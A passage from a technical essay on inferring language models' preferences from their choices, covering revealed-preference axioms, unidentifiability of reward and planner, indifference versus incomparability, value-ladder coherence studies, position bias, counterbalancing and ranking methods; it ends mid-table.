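Suppose a user posts a credible threat of violence, and an observer asks a model to choose between leaving the post up and adding a warning label. The model refuses both. If the observer discards the refusal as invalid, they learn nothing from this menu. If they instead treat refusal as an option that is always available, they can infer that the model ranks refusal above both mild actions, but not which of the two it ranks higher.

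The observer then adds "refer to a human moderator", and the model picks the warning label. It refused the label on the short menu and chose it on the long one, which violates WARP. Sen's argument suggests two explanations that involve no error:

- The longer menu tells the model that human moderators exist. A label now makes sense as a stopgap until one of them sees the post.
- On the short menu, picking the label would mean accepting it as an adequate response to a threat. The model may follow a norm against doing so when the list contains nothing stronger.

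The observer can test the first explanation by stating on both menus that a human moderator will review the post. If the missing information caused the reversal, the model should now pick the label both times.

For the second case, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) extends revealed preference to choices made under a norm. The observer specifies which options the norm forbids on each menu, then asks whether a ranking explains the choices among the remaining options. A norm against mild responses to threats would exclude both actions on the short menu, so the refusal there would no longer count against the label.

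Such explanations need limits, because an observer could describe every option together with its menu, treating "label, when referral is available" and "label, when referral is unavailable" as different options. No option would then appear on two menus, so no picks could contradict each other. As Sen argued, the observer needs a reason from outside the picks to accept one redescription and reject another.

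### Can behaviour separate the ranking from the procedure?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in its most general form. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores its possible actions, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer both $R$ and $p$. For choices from menus, $R$ corresponds to the ranking and $p$ to the whole process that leads from the ranking to a choice, including attention, interpretation and error.

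Any reward function fits any behaviour $\pi$, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$. This holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more data cannot help.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. They show that three useless explanations are close to the shortest possible:

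- The agent has no preferences and its planner simply produces the observed behaviour.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and its planner maximises that reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner minimises reward.

Reversing both the ranking and the choice rule in any explanation also leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Suppose a model always picks as if it ranked metaphors > clues > conversion > sorting. It could instead have the reverse ranking and always take the option it ranks lowest. Both explanations predict the same pick from all eleven menus, and the instruction "take the last" is as short as "take the first".

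These results assume a programming language that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the useless ones, since it has to specify every human bias in detail. Irrelevant numbers, for example, seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture could be wrong, because the reasonable explanation, though long, could still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour. Even then, its mirror image would be about as short, so we could not use simplicity to choose between them.

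The mirror image matters less when "preference" means only a pattern in choices, because the observer can then stipulate that a system ranks highest the option it takes first. But the problem returns as soon as the observer treats some picks as mistakes. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of each pair, which treats the effect of position as part of the procedure rather than the preference. The picks are equally compatible with a model that values taking whatever comes first. Most people would find that interpretation perverse, but their reason for rejecting it does not come from the choices.

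#### What modest assumptions restore

Armstrong and Mindermann think inference may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let us infer the rest.

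Limited attention and monotonic interpretation are small examples. Each restricts the procedure without fixing it completely, and the four contradictory picks over a, b and c show how the answer depends on the restriction:

| Assumption about the procedure | Rankings that fit the four picks |
|---|---|
| The model takes the best option listed | None |
| The model has an attention filter | c > a > b and c > b > a |
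| The model interprets menus monotonically | c > a > b and c > b > a |
| The model may overlook any options | All six |

Both middle assumptions imply that c ranks first, but they lead to different predictions for a menu that lists only c. With an attention filter, the model must pick c because it can only consider options on the menu. With monotonic interpretation, the model must pick something else. It would have picked c on either pair if it had considered c, so it did not consider c on those menus and cannot consider it when c is listed alone. Testing the model on the menu with only c can therefore rule out at least one of the two assumptions. If the model picks c, the attention filter remains possible, but the model may instead have considered all three options every time and made a mistake on the full menu.

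## Does an even split mean indifference?

To build a ranking, an observer has to know which of two options a model favours. If the model picks metaphors in 50 of 100 trials and clues in the other 50, neither task leads. The natural conclusion is that the model values them equally, but four different causes can produce this share:

- **Equal value:** the model values the two tasks the same, and something arbitrary settles each pick.
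- **No comparison:** the model has no order between the two tasks, though it may rank each of them against others.
- **Position habit:** the model picks whichever task comes first, and the observer has pooled the two orders.
- **Opposed rankings:** the model follows a ranking with metaphors on top in half the trials and one with clues on top in the rest.

The two tasks should share a place in the ranking only if the system values them equally. If it values metaphors and clues equally and prefers clues to sorting, it should also prefer metaphors to sorting. The other three causes of an even split don't support that prediction.

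A position habit is the easiest to detect, because the observer only has to look at the results for each order separately. Buchanan and Foster's reflexivity test, which puts the same option under both letters, is another check. The observer should rule out a position habit first, because a strong enough habit can look like a lack of comparison in the next test.

### The small-improvement test

If two options are equal, a slightly better version of one should beat the other. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes an attitude that fails this test. Someone with this attitude has no preference between A and B and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, but still has no preference between A+ and B. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

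Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) describes someone choosing between a career in corporate law and one in philosophy, neither of which seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made the legal career better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published an earlier version of this argument, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

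An observer can run the test on a language model. Suppose the model splits evenly between clues and a long sorting task, and picks a shorter sorting task over the long one in 95% of trials. If the even split means equal value, the shorter task should also beat clues in about 95% of trials. If it wins only 52% of them, clues and the long task were not equal in value, and the three shares together violate strong stochastic transitivity. Twenty trials are usually enough to distinguish 52% from 95%, but distinguishing 52% from exactly 50% takes about 2,500. The observer can therefore rule out equality with few trials, but can hardly ever show that an improvement made no difference at all.

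Philosophers disagree about what a failed test means. One objection is that people may simply not know which career is better. Chang replies with a choice between coffee and tea, judged only by which tastes better to the drinker. It is hard to see what fact the drinker could be missing. Another objection is that "better" may be vague, like "bald", with borderline cases in which no answer is definitely right. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the test can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from true incomparability. Chang herself thinks some such options are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

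An observer of a language model doesn't have to settle this dispute, because ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity could all lead to the same choices. A failed test shows that the options should not share a place in the ranking, whatever the reason.

### A test that uses any third option

Eliaz and Ok's *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006) showed that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness using choices alone. Under their criterion, two options count as equal only if the agent treats them alike when comparing each with every other option. The small-improvement test uses an improved version of one option for this comparison, but any other option can be used.

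*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives an example with three holiday destinations, in which the traveller may name more than one as acceptable. The example has the same pattern as the earlier case of non-transitive ties. The traveller names only Amsterdam when offered Amsterdam and Brussels, but names both options when offered Korea and either city. When offered all three, the traveller names Amsterdam and Korea.

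Korea can't be equal to both cities, because Amsterdam beats Brussels. By the Eliaz–Ok criterion it is equal to neither, because the traveller treats it differently from each. Korea doesn't beat Brussels, as Amsterdam does, and it doesn't lose to Amsterdam, as Brussels does.

These choices violate Sen's condition β, and therefore the version of WARP that allows ties, because adding Amsterdam breaks the tie between Brussels and Korea. Eliaz and Ok replace WARP with a weaker axiom. It requires the traveller to name Brussels from a menu only if, for each option they do name from that menu, they have at some point named Brussels when that option was available. The traveller never names Brussels when Amsterdam is available, so not naming it from the full menu is consistent with the axiom. Schenone splits WARP into two conditions. The first makes the order revealed by choices from pairs complete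 and transitive, and the second makes that order explain the choices from larger menus. The traveller's choices violate only the first. They never name an option that loses to another on the menu, so the order is usable even though it has gaps.

#### From named options to choice shares

*Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) applies the criterion to an agent that names one option at a time but varies between trials. In the paper's example, the agent always picks y over z, but picks x half the time when x is paired with either one. When offered all three, it picks x half the time and y half the time. If the even splits meant indifference, y and z would again have to be equal, but the agent always picks y over z. It must therefore be undecided between x and the other two.

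Ok and Tserenjigmid's method considers only whether an option's share is zero, one or something in between. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero gives every listed option a share above zero, so it passes the test for indifference among all of them. They give the example of an agent that picks x over y in 99% of trials. Its picks fit indifference, but a strict preference with occasional mistakes is more plausible. They therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference.

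The observer could instead count a share of 95% or more as "always", but this can make a model look undecided when it isn't. Suppose a model follows Bradley–Terry scores of 3.2 for A+, 1.6 for B and 0 for A. It chooses A+ over A in 96% of trials, which counts as always. It chooses A+ over B in only 83%, and B over A in 83%, so it seems undecided between B and each of the others. Yet it has a single ranking, with B in the middle. The observer should also require shares close to one half before calling the model undecided about a pair.

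#### Indecision or opposed rankings?

Even perfectly measured choice shares may not distinguish indecision from opposed rankings. Suppose a model follows x > y > z in half the trials and y > z > x in the other half. Then it always chooses y over z, splits evenly between x and either alternative, and chooses x half the time and y half the time when offered all three. These are the same shares as in Ok and Tserenjigmid's example. Improving x slightly doesn't separate the two explanations either, since x would still come last in the second ranking.

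The observer needs answers that come from the same draw, and one way to get them is to offer {x, y} and {x, z} in a single context. If the model draws one ranking for the whole context, it chooses x both times or neither time. If each choice is a separate coin toss, it chooses x exactly once in half the contexts. But the model can read its first answer before giving the second, and may stay consistent with it for that reason alone.

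| Cause of the even split | Share when listed first, then second | A slightly better version against the other option | Two related questions in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 50%, 50% | Wins about as often as it beats the original | Unrelated answers |
| No comparison | 50%, 50% | Still near 50% | Unrelated answers |
| Position habit | 100%, 0% | Still near 50% after pooling | Answers follow position |
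| Opposed rankings | 50%, 50% | Still near 50% | Answers fit one ranking |

The table describes pure cases. A real model may combine several causes, for example a weak position habit with a small difference in value.

#### Letting the system decline to choose

Some experiments let people avoid a forced choice. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, let 282 people pick several gift-card bundles from each menu, and compared a treatment that required a choice with one that didn't. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) studied people who sometimes put off choosing. For most of those who departed from rational choice only by deferring, a model with gaps in the ranking explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. In that model, a person chooses an option only if it beats all the others on the menu, and otherwise defers.

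Offering a language model a "can't decide" option may not reliably reveal gaps in its preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a description of another agent's incomplete preferences and answered questions about pairs of options, including pairs that the description left unranked. The correct answer for those pairs was "can't decide", but the models almost never gave it, even when the researchers put the preferences into ordinary language and cut the prompt down to the one relevant list. This doesn't directly show how models report their own preferences. But if a model rarely identifies gaps in preferences it can read, an observer shouldn't conclude that its own ranking is complete just because it doesn't answer "can't decide".

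### Value ladders

*Incoherent Values?*, by Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar, builds on Hare's idea at scale. It starts from a preference instead of a tie. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B.

For each outcome taken from the *Utility Engineering* collection, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions, changing one property. Together with the original, these form a ladder of seven tiers. In one ladder, the original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes". The lowest tier is "a faint flicker of contentment", and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

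Human reviewers flagged 35 of the 146 ladders for revision, and a judge model, GPT-5.5, then audited them all. To stay in, a ladder had to meet three conditions:

- GPT-5.5 ordered at least 95% of its pairs of tiers as intended.
- GPT-5.5 recovered the whole order from a shuffled list.
- GPT-5.5 did not repeatedly find that most steps changed something other than the intended property.

One hundred of the 146 ladders met all three conditions. The last condition was lenient because it did not exclude the 115 ladders with inconclusive results. Only nine passed it outright.

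Ajayi and colleagues then paired each tier with the same 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. They collected 20 answers per pair at temperature zero, ten in each order. Each combination of ladder and fixed alternative gives a curve of seven choice shares, one per tier, so each model has 3,000 curves. They count a curve as coherent only if it never falls from one tier to the next, a condition they call strict monotonicity.

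They tested 16 configurations, nine without reasoning and seven with it. When choosing between two tiers of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time, partly because the audit had already removed ladders whose tiers were hard to order. Against the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the curves never fell as the tiers improved. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, chose "happy" over the alligator less often than it chose "mild, low-key happiness" over the alligator, and the rate at which it chose happiness fell again at the top of the ladder.

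#### Reasoning and size

Six models took the test both with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of their curves that never fell and the percentage with a statistically significant rising trend.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
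| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the first score in five of the six models, by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family but by only two to four in Opus and Nemotron. It also made a significant rising trend less common in all six. Both changes would occur if reasoning made more curves flat, with the model choosing the same side at every tier. A flat curve can be coherent, since it's reasonable to rank saving an alligator above any ten minutes of happiness. But a higher score then doesn't necessarily mean that the model ordered the tiers better.

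Model size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and the three-billion-parameter Ministral 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent. They tested only one model family at several sizes, so the results cast doubt on a strong effect of size but can't rule one out.

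### How much of the incoherence is noise?

Ajayi and colleagues write that a coherent model would score near 100%. That would be true if the observer knew the exact choice shares. With 20 independent trials per tier, even a coherent model would often fail:

| True shares at the seven tiers | Chance that the measured curve never falls |
|---|---|
| 50% at every tier | 0.2% |
| 99% at every tier | 31% |
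| 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% | 40% |

The last row is the researchers' own example of a curve that passes. If those were a model's true shares, sampling error would produce at least one drop in 60% of its measured curves. More trials would fix this for the rising curve, but a curve that is flat at a share between 0 and 100% would fail more often because exact ties between tiers would become rarer.

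These figures are upper limits on sampling noise because the researchers set the temperature to zero. Repeated answers to the same prompt then mostly agree, and Ajayi and colleagues report that shares were usually near zero or one. If the repeats agree completely, 20 trials amount to two answers, one for each order, and the share can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A flat curve then always passes. Although the measure can penalize small random variation, a model that always picks the first option would get a perfect score, with a share of 50% at every tier. So would a model that had no comparison between the ladder and the alternative and defaulted to the first option.

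Without sampling noise, a drop must come from the prompt, but it could still reflect the wording more than the value. The fourth tier keeps the short original sentence, while Opus wrote the other six. In the happiness ladder, those six are much longer and more detailed than the fourth, and one of GLM's two drops occurs between the third tier and the fourth. Testing several wordings of each tier would show whether such drops persist.

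The lowest score, 10.1%, is especially hard to interpret. It belongs to GLM-4.5 Base, which was pretrained but had no further training. The researchers scored this model from the probabilities of the two letters, not from sampled answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so a curve fails if it drops by even a tiny fraction of a point. That may explain why so few of this model's curves passed even though 87.4% had a significant rising trend.

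Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection that strict monotonicity is too harsh, and report three gentler measures:

- **Closest smooth trend:** isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the seven points that never changes direction. It explained 93.2% of the variation on average. Seven random values would average somewhere between 27 and 53%, so the curves have real structure. But the measure accepts a falling curve as readily as a rising one.
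- **Rising trend:** the Jonckheere–Terpstra test found a significant rise across the tiers in 77.2% of curves. It treats the 20 answers as independent, so at temperature zero it probably overstates the evidence.
- **Prediction:** the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder option and one in which it didn't, the formula rated the right trial as more likely 91.8% of the time on average. After the researchers shuffled the tier labels, this fell to 66.4%.

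Together, these measures show that models respond to the broad order of the tiers. The scores also imply that at least a fifth of all curves have both a significant rise and one or more drops. It is unknown how many of the drops are real. The researchers define two suitable checks, one that resamples the answers and one that counts only drops too large to be sampling error, but they report no results from either.

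They also argue that noise would spread failures evenly across topics, whereas models failed most often on religion and personal freedom. But noise can also produce an uneven spread, because it causes more drops where shares are near one half or neighbouring tiers are close in value. The comparison also relies on only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

### What the ladders show about the 2025 claim

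Mazeika and colleagues reported that large models' preferences almost never form cycles and fit a single set of scores. A drop in a ladder curve doesn't always contradict the finding about cycles. Suppose a model picks tier 4 over the alligator in 90% of trials and tier 5 over it in 80%, but prefers tier 5 to tier 4. Its majority choices still rank tier 5 first, tier 4 second and the alligator last. The drop violates strong stochastic transitivity, which Bradley–Terry requires but a ranking doesn't. The choices form a cycle only if the drop crosses one half, so that tier 4 beats the alligator but tier 5 loses to it. Ajayi and colleagues' headline score counts both kinds of drop in the same way.

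The study shows that accurate predictions of a model's choices are weak evidence that it has a fine-grained ranking. In GLM-4.5 Base, knowing the tier improved predictions for 99% of ladders, even though only 10.1% of its curves never fell. Scores fitted to hundreds of widely spaced outcomes could hide the same problem. An observer can be fairly confident that a model ranks intense happiness above faint contentment, but should be much less confident about how either ranks against an alligator's life. When an alternative falls between two neighbouring tiers, or the shares stay near one half across several tiers, the data support a range of places in the ranking rather than one place.

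## Which ways of asking hold up against inconsistency?

An observer can choose questions that limit how much a model's inconsistency distorts the ranking, but each method protects against only some faults. For example, asking every question in both orders corrects for the effect of an option's position, but doesn't help when the model's choice depends on which other options are offered.

### Preferences that position hides

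Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three models, all now superseded, to choose between job candidates' CVs and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four tiers of quality and paired options from the same tier. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The effect of position therefore depends on which options are offered, as it did for portfolios.

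In the colour task, with the temperature at zero, the three models chose almost entirely by position. Each model faced one pair of colours per tier, and in all 12 cases it picked the same position at least 98% of the time. Pooled over both orders, the choices in every pair split evenly between the two colours. Yin and colleagues had deliberately selected pairs in which neither colour consistently won, so they expected some such effect. When they repeated the questions at a temperature of 1, one colour won significantly more often in eight of the 12 cases.

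They use the two temperatures to sort preferences into three classes:

- A preference is **robust** if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero, and picks it more than half the time at temperature 1.
- It is **fragile** if position decides at temperature zero, but one option wins more than half the pooled trials at temperature 1.
- The model is **indifferent** if position decides at temperature zero and the pooled trials split evenly at temperature 1.

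When the model's preference is fragile, it will pick the option it likes less if that option is in the position it tends to choose. In eight of these cases, the position habit hid a preference, which qualifies the view of Mazeika and colleagues that models use position to express indifference.

The other four cases may not reflect indifference either. Yin and colleagues ran 50 trials in each order, 100 in total. With that many trials, a true tendency to choose one option 55% of the time would reach significance at most about one time in seven.

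### Why averaging both orders works

Counterbalancing means asking the same question with the options in every order. A pair takes two prompts, and if position has a fixed effect, we can prove that averaging the two answers favours the better option.

Suppose the log-odds of picking A over B would be $d$ without any effect of position, and coming first adds $b$ to an option's log-odds. A's log-odds are then $d+b$ when it comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second. Let $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ be the choice share that corresponds to log-odds of $z$. A's average share over the two orders is

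$$\bar{P}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(b+d)-\sigma(b-d)\right]$$

The second form uses $\sigma(d-b) = 1-\sigma(b-d)$. Because $\sigma$ always rises with $z$, the last bracket is positive exactly when $b+d > b-d$, which means when $d$ is positive. The better option therefore has the larger average share, however strong the push is and whichever position it favours.

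The lead may be very small, though. Suppose A would win 60% of trials without any effect of position, so $d$ is about 0.4, and $b$ is 2. If the model answers immediately, the temperature divides both numbers:

| Temperature | A's share when first | A's share when second | Average | Trials for a 95% chance that A leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.2% | 50.1% | about 3,700 |
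| 0.5 | 99% | 4% | 51.6% | about 260 |
| 1 | 92% | 17% | 54.2% | about 160 |
| 2 | 77% | 31% | 53.9% | about 340 |

At a temperature near zero, the model always takes the first option because its bias toward that position is stronger than its preference. When both orders are tested, the model picks each option half the time, so the observer can't tell which one it prefers. Yin and colleagues found that raising the temperature reveals the preference. At very high temperatures, though, every share approaches one half, which hides the preference again.

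An observer who can read the probabilities of the two letters doesn't need to sample, because the two log-odds, $d+b$ and $d-b$, average to exactly $d$.

Averaging correctly identifies the preferred option in each pair even if the push differs from pair to pair, because the proof treats each pair separately. The size of the lead is less reliable, because a strong push pulls a pair's average share towards one half. The observer can therefore compare the shares of two pairs only if the push was similar in both.

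#### How much order matters in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that order matters much less in frontier models such as GPT-5.2 than in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and hardly at all in models that reason at length. It tested the models on multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents, which usually have a right answer.

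The order of the options matters more when the judgement is difficult. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better summary in 1,200 pairs, each shown in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

*Tampered ML* (2026) paired research designs with versions that contained a planted flaw. Models often picked the original in one order but not in the other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. When Opus picked the original in only one order, it identified the flaw in its explanation 92% of the time. Those correct picks were therefore mostly not luck, which is a good reason to average the two orders instead of discarding pairs where the pick changes.

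Counterbalancing removes only the effects that the observer varies, so even *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, which varied order, labels and wording, may have missed some. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put yes-or-no questions about 20 moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials. Huang separately varied the order of the answers, their labels, and whether the question was about approval or opposition. Several of the newest models seemed almost unbiased in the usual test, which only flips the question, but the full design revealed a bias towards one kind of verdict that swapping words and positions can't expose. Asking about one option at a time therefore avoids the effects of menu position but may introduce another bias.

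#### Menus of three or more

Larger menus can be listed in more orders. Three options have six possible orders, and swapping only the first and last would miss a bias towards the middle position. Yin and colleagues found such a bias in two of the models they tested. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle of three colours in one tier.

A common shortcut is to rotate the list so that each option appears once in each position, which takes three orders for three options. This can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose A, B and C have Luce weights of 1, 1.1 and 5, and the first, second and third positions multiply an option's weight by 9, 3 and 1. Over the rotations ABC, CAB and BCA, A's average share is 20.7% and B's is 19.8%, although B has the higher weight. A gains because it comes first when C, the strongest option, comes last. Over all six orders, B averages 21.0%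 and A averages 19.4%.

If each list position multiplies an option's Luce weight by a fixed amount, a better option always has a higher average chance of being chosen than a worse one across all possible orders. Ten options have too many orders to use them all, so the observer should shuffle the list separately for each trial.

### What one wrong answer does

Even when the observer controls for the position of the options, a model sometimes picks the lower-ranked one. How much this matters depends on how the observer uses the answer.

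Suppose an observer ranks eight options by quicksort. This method compares one option, called the pivot, with all the others, splits them into a higher and a lower group, and then sorts each group in the same way. The pivot is the fifth-best option, and the model makes one mistake, picking the pivot over the best option. The best option therefore joins the sixth, seventh and eighth in the lower group. It beats all three but finishes fifth overall, because the observer never compares it with the second, third or fourth, which are in the higher group.

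In a full round robin, where the observer asks about every pair, the same mistake leaves the best option with six wins out of seven. It ties for first with the second-best, and the observer can break the tie by checking which of them won their direct comparison. The fourth- and fifth-best options also tie. The answers form three cycles, and the only comparison that appears in all three is the wrong one, so the observer knows which question to repeat. The round robin takes 28 questions, while quicksort takes between 13 and 16 in this example.

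*How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (Gui and Shen, 2026) analyses methods that skip any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If a wrong answer about a quicksort pivot reverses the options ranked $i$ and $q$, it puts $q-i$ pairs in the wrong order, or four pairs in the example. When errors are rare and independent and there are eight options, quicksort with random pivots produces about 1.4 times as many wrongly ordered pairs as asking about every pair and taking each answer as it stands. The ratio approaches two for long lists.

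#### Making sorting safer

An observer can also repeat each comparison until a wrong majority is unlikely. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds this to standard sorting methods. Its method collects a few pilot answers, estimates how many trials each pair will need, and sets each pair's error tolerance accordingly. Close pairs need many more trials. Reducing the chance of a wrong majority to 1% takes about 20 trials if the AI chooses the preferred option 73% of the time, but about 540 if it does so 55% of the time.

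Repeating the question doesn't help if the model always picks the pivot over the best option. This could happen in practice, since GPT-4o-mini mostly repeated its contradictory picks in PrefGraph's tests.

Sorting has nevertheless worked well for ranking search results. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) reports good rankings from heapsort, another sorting method, with a language model making the comparisons. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) found that ranking quality changed little between heapsort and quicksort. But in search, the main goal is to put relevant documents near the top, so mistakes further down matter less than they would to an observer who wants the whole ranking.

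### Counting wins

After a round robin, the simplest way to get a ranking is to count wins. An option's Borda score is its average share of wins against all the others:

$$B_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

Shah and Wainwright (2015) prove in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that counting works without any model of how the choices arise. The shares may violate Bradley–Terry or strong stochastic transitivity, and the majorities may even form cycles. If the scores on either side of a cut-off are far enough apart, counting will very probably find the correct set of options above it. They also prove that no other method can succeed with gaps smaller by more than a constant factor.

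The constants are conservative. For ten options and a gap of 0.05, the guarantee requires about 1,500 trials per pair to keep the risk of error below 1%, while a direct calculation suggests that about 110 would be enough to separate two options with that gap.

Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Spectral MLE, a more elaborate method designed for Bradley–Terry data. Each method had to find the best 125 of 500 simulated options, and both succeeded every time when the data came from a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model. Shah and Wainwright then added one option that always beat the top quarter and lost to everything else. Counting still succeeded, but Spectral MLE failed. The same happened, though less consistently, when the data mixed two groups with opposite rankings. Counting also did better on three sets of human answers, in which 17% to 40% of the answers were wrong.

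An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as the Borda score when every pair comes up equally often, so these results don't mean that counting always beats it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the two rankings may differ when some pairs come up more often than others.

For example, a model's choices might form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of trials. If the observer asks about every pair equally often, both methods tie all three options. But if the observer asks about A and B ten times as often as about the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first, C second and B last. Asking most often about B and C would put B first instead. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the order comes entirely from the observer's choice of questions. This is a risk for adaptive methods like that of Mazeika and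 colleagues, which sample some pairs more than others. Averaging the shares avoids this problem if the observer has asked about every pair at least a few times.

#### When the Borda score misleads

The Borda score can rank an option above another that beats it. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C, but position has a strong effect whenever A is on the menu. After averaging both orders, the shares might be:

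- A beats B in 51% of trials.
- A beats C in 60%.
- B beats C in 90%.

B's score is 69.5% and A's is 55.5%, so B ranks first even though A beats both B and C. If the observer drops C from the list, A ranks first, so the method itself creates a menu reversal.

This can't happen when the shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but language models often violate it. The observer can guard against the problem by also counting how many *opponents* each option beats. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none. This count ignores the size of each lead, so it is more sensitive to errors in close pairs. When the two counts disagree, the observer should report the disagreement and check whether position distorts some pairs more than others.

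### What triples add

Two options may become more or less attractive together, and choices between pairs also can't reveal this, however many trials are run. If a model sometimes leans towards creative work, for example, metaphors and clues will both gain value on those trials.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Thurstone's model in which the random errors of different options can be correlated. It proves that for any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average values and correlations produce exactly the same choice shares on every pair. For example, if all the options have the same average value, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

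Picks from triples remove the ambiguity. Combined with the shares from pairs, they give the probability of each complete order of three options:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is picked from } \{i,j,k\})$$

If $j$ beats $k$ but isn't the best of the three, then $i$ must be the best. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine all the averages and correlations, up to shifts and rescaling that never affect a choice.

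Suppose metaphors, clues and sorting have equal average values and equal variances. If their errors are independent, a model choosing from all three picks each task in a third of the trials. If the errors for metaphors and clues have a correlation of 0.9, the model picks sorting in 45% of trials and each of the other two in about 27.5%. Metaphors and clues split the trials in which the creative tasks have high values, and the model picks sorting in nearly all of the rest.

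Correlation can therefore change which option wins most often. If metaphors and clues are slightly better than sorting on average, so that each beats it in 52% of pairwise trials, sorting still wins about 43% of trials on the full menu, more than either of the others. An observer who used only pairs would rank sorting last, which is correct for average value but gives the wrong prediction for the most common choice from all three.

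In this model, pairs are enough to rank the options by average value, and the observer needs triples only to predict choices from larger menus. Triples can also reveal menu effects that the model doesn't cover, such as the compromise effect, but they require more prompts. Ten options form 45 pairs, or 90 prompts in both orders, and 120 triples, or 720 prompts in all six orders. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that an observer can estimate their model from a well-chosen subset of the triples.

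*On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends counting to rankings of three or more options at a time, again without assuming a particular model of choice. An observer can therefore use larger menus without relying on the Bradley–Terry model.

### Ranking a long list

The method that needs the fewest queries is to show the model every option and ask for a complete ranking. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) tried this to get rankings of 100 political statements from simulated voters, each a language model given a description of a person to imitate. They report that even the most capable models of the time frequently returned the statements in the order of the list or in exactly the reverse order.

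They tried two alternatives with GPT-5 mini. In the first, the model ranked its ten favourite and ten least favourite statements, then did the same with the remaining 80, and so on for five rounds. In the second, it gave every statement a score. They collected rankings from 100 simulated voters at three levels of reasoning:

| Method | Reasoning | Different rankings among 100 voters | Correlation with the listed order |
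|---|---|---|---|
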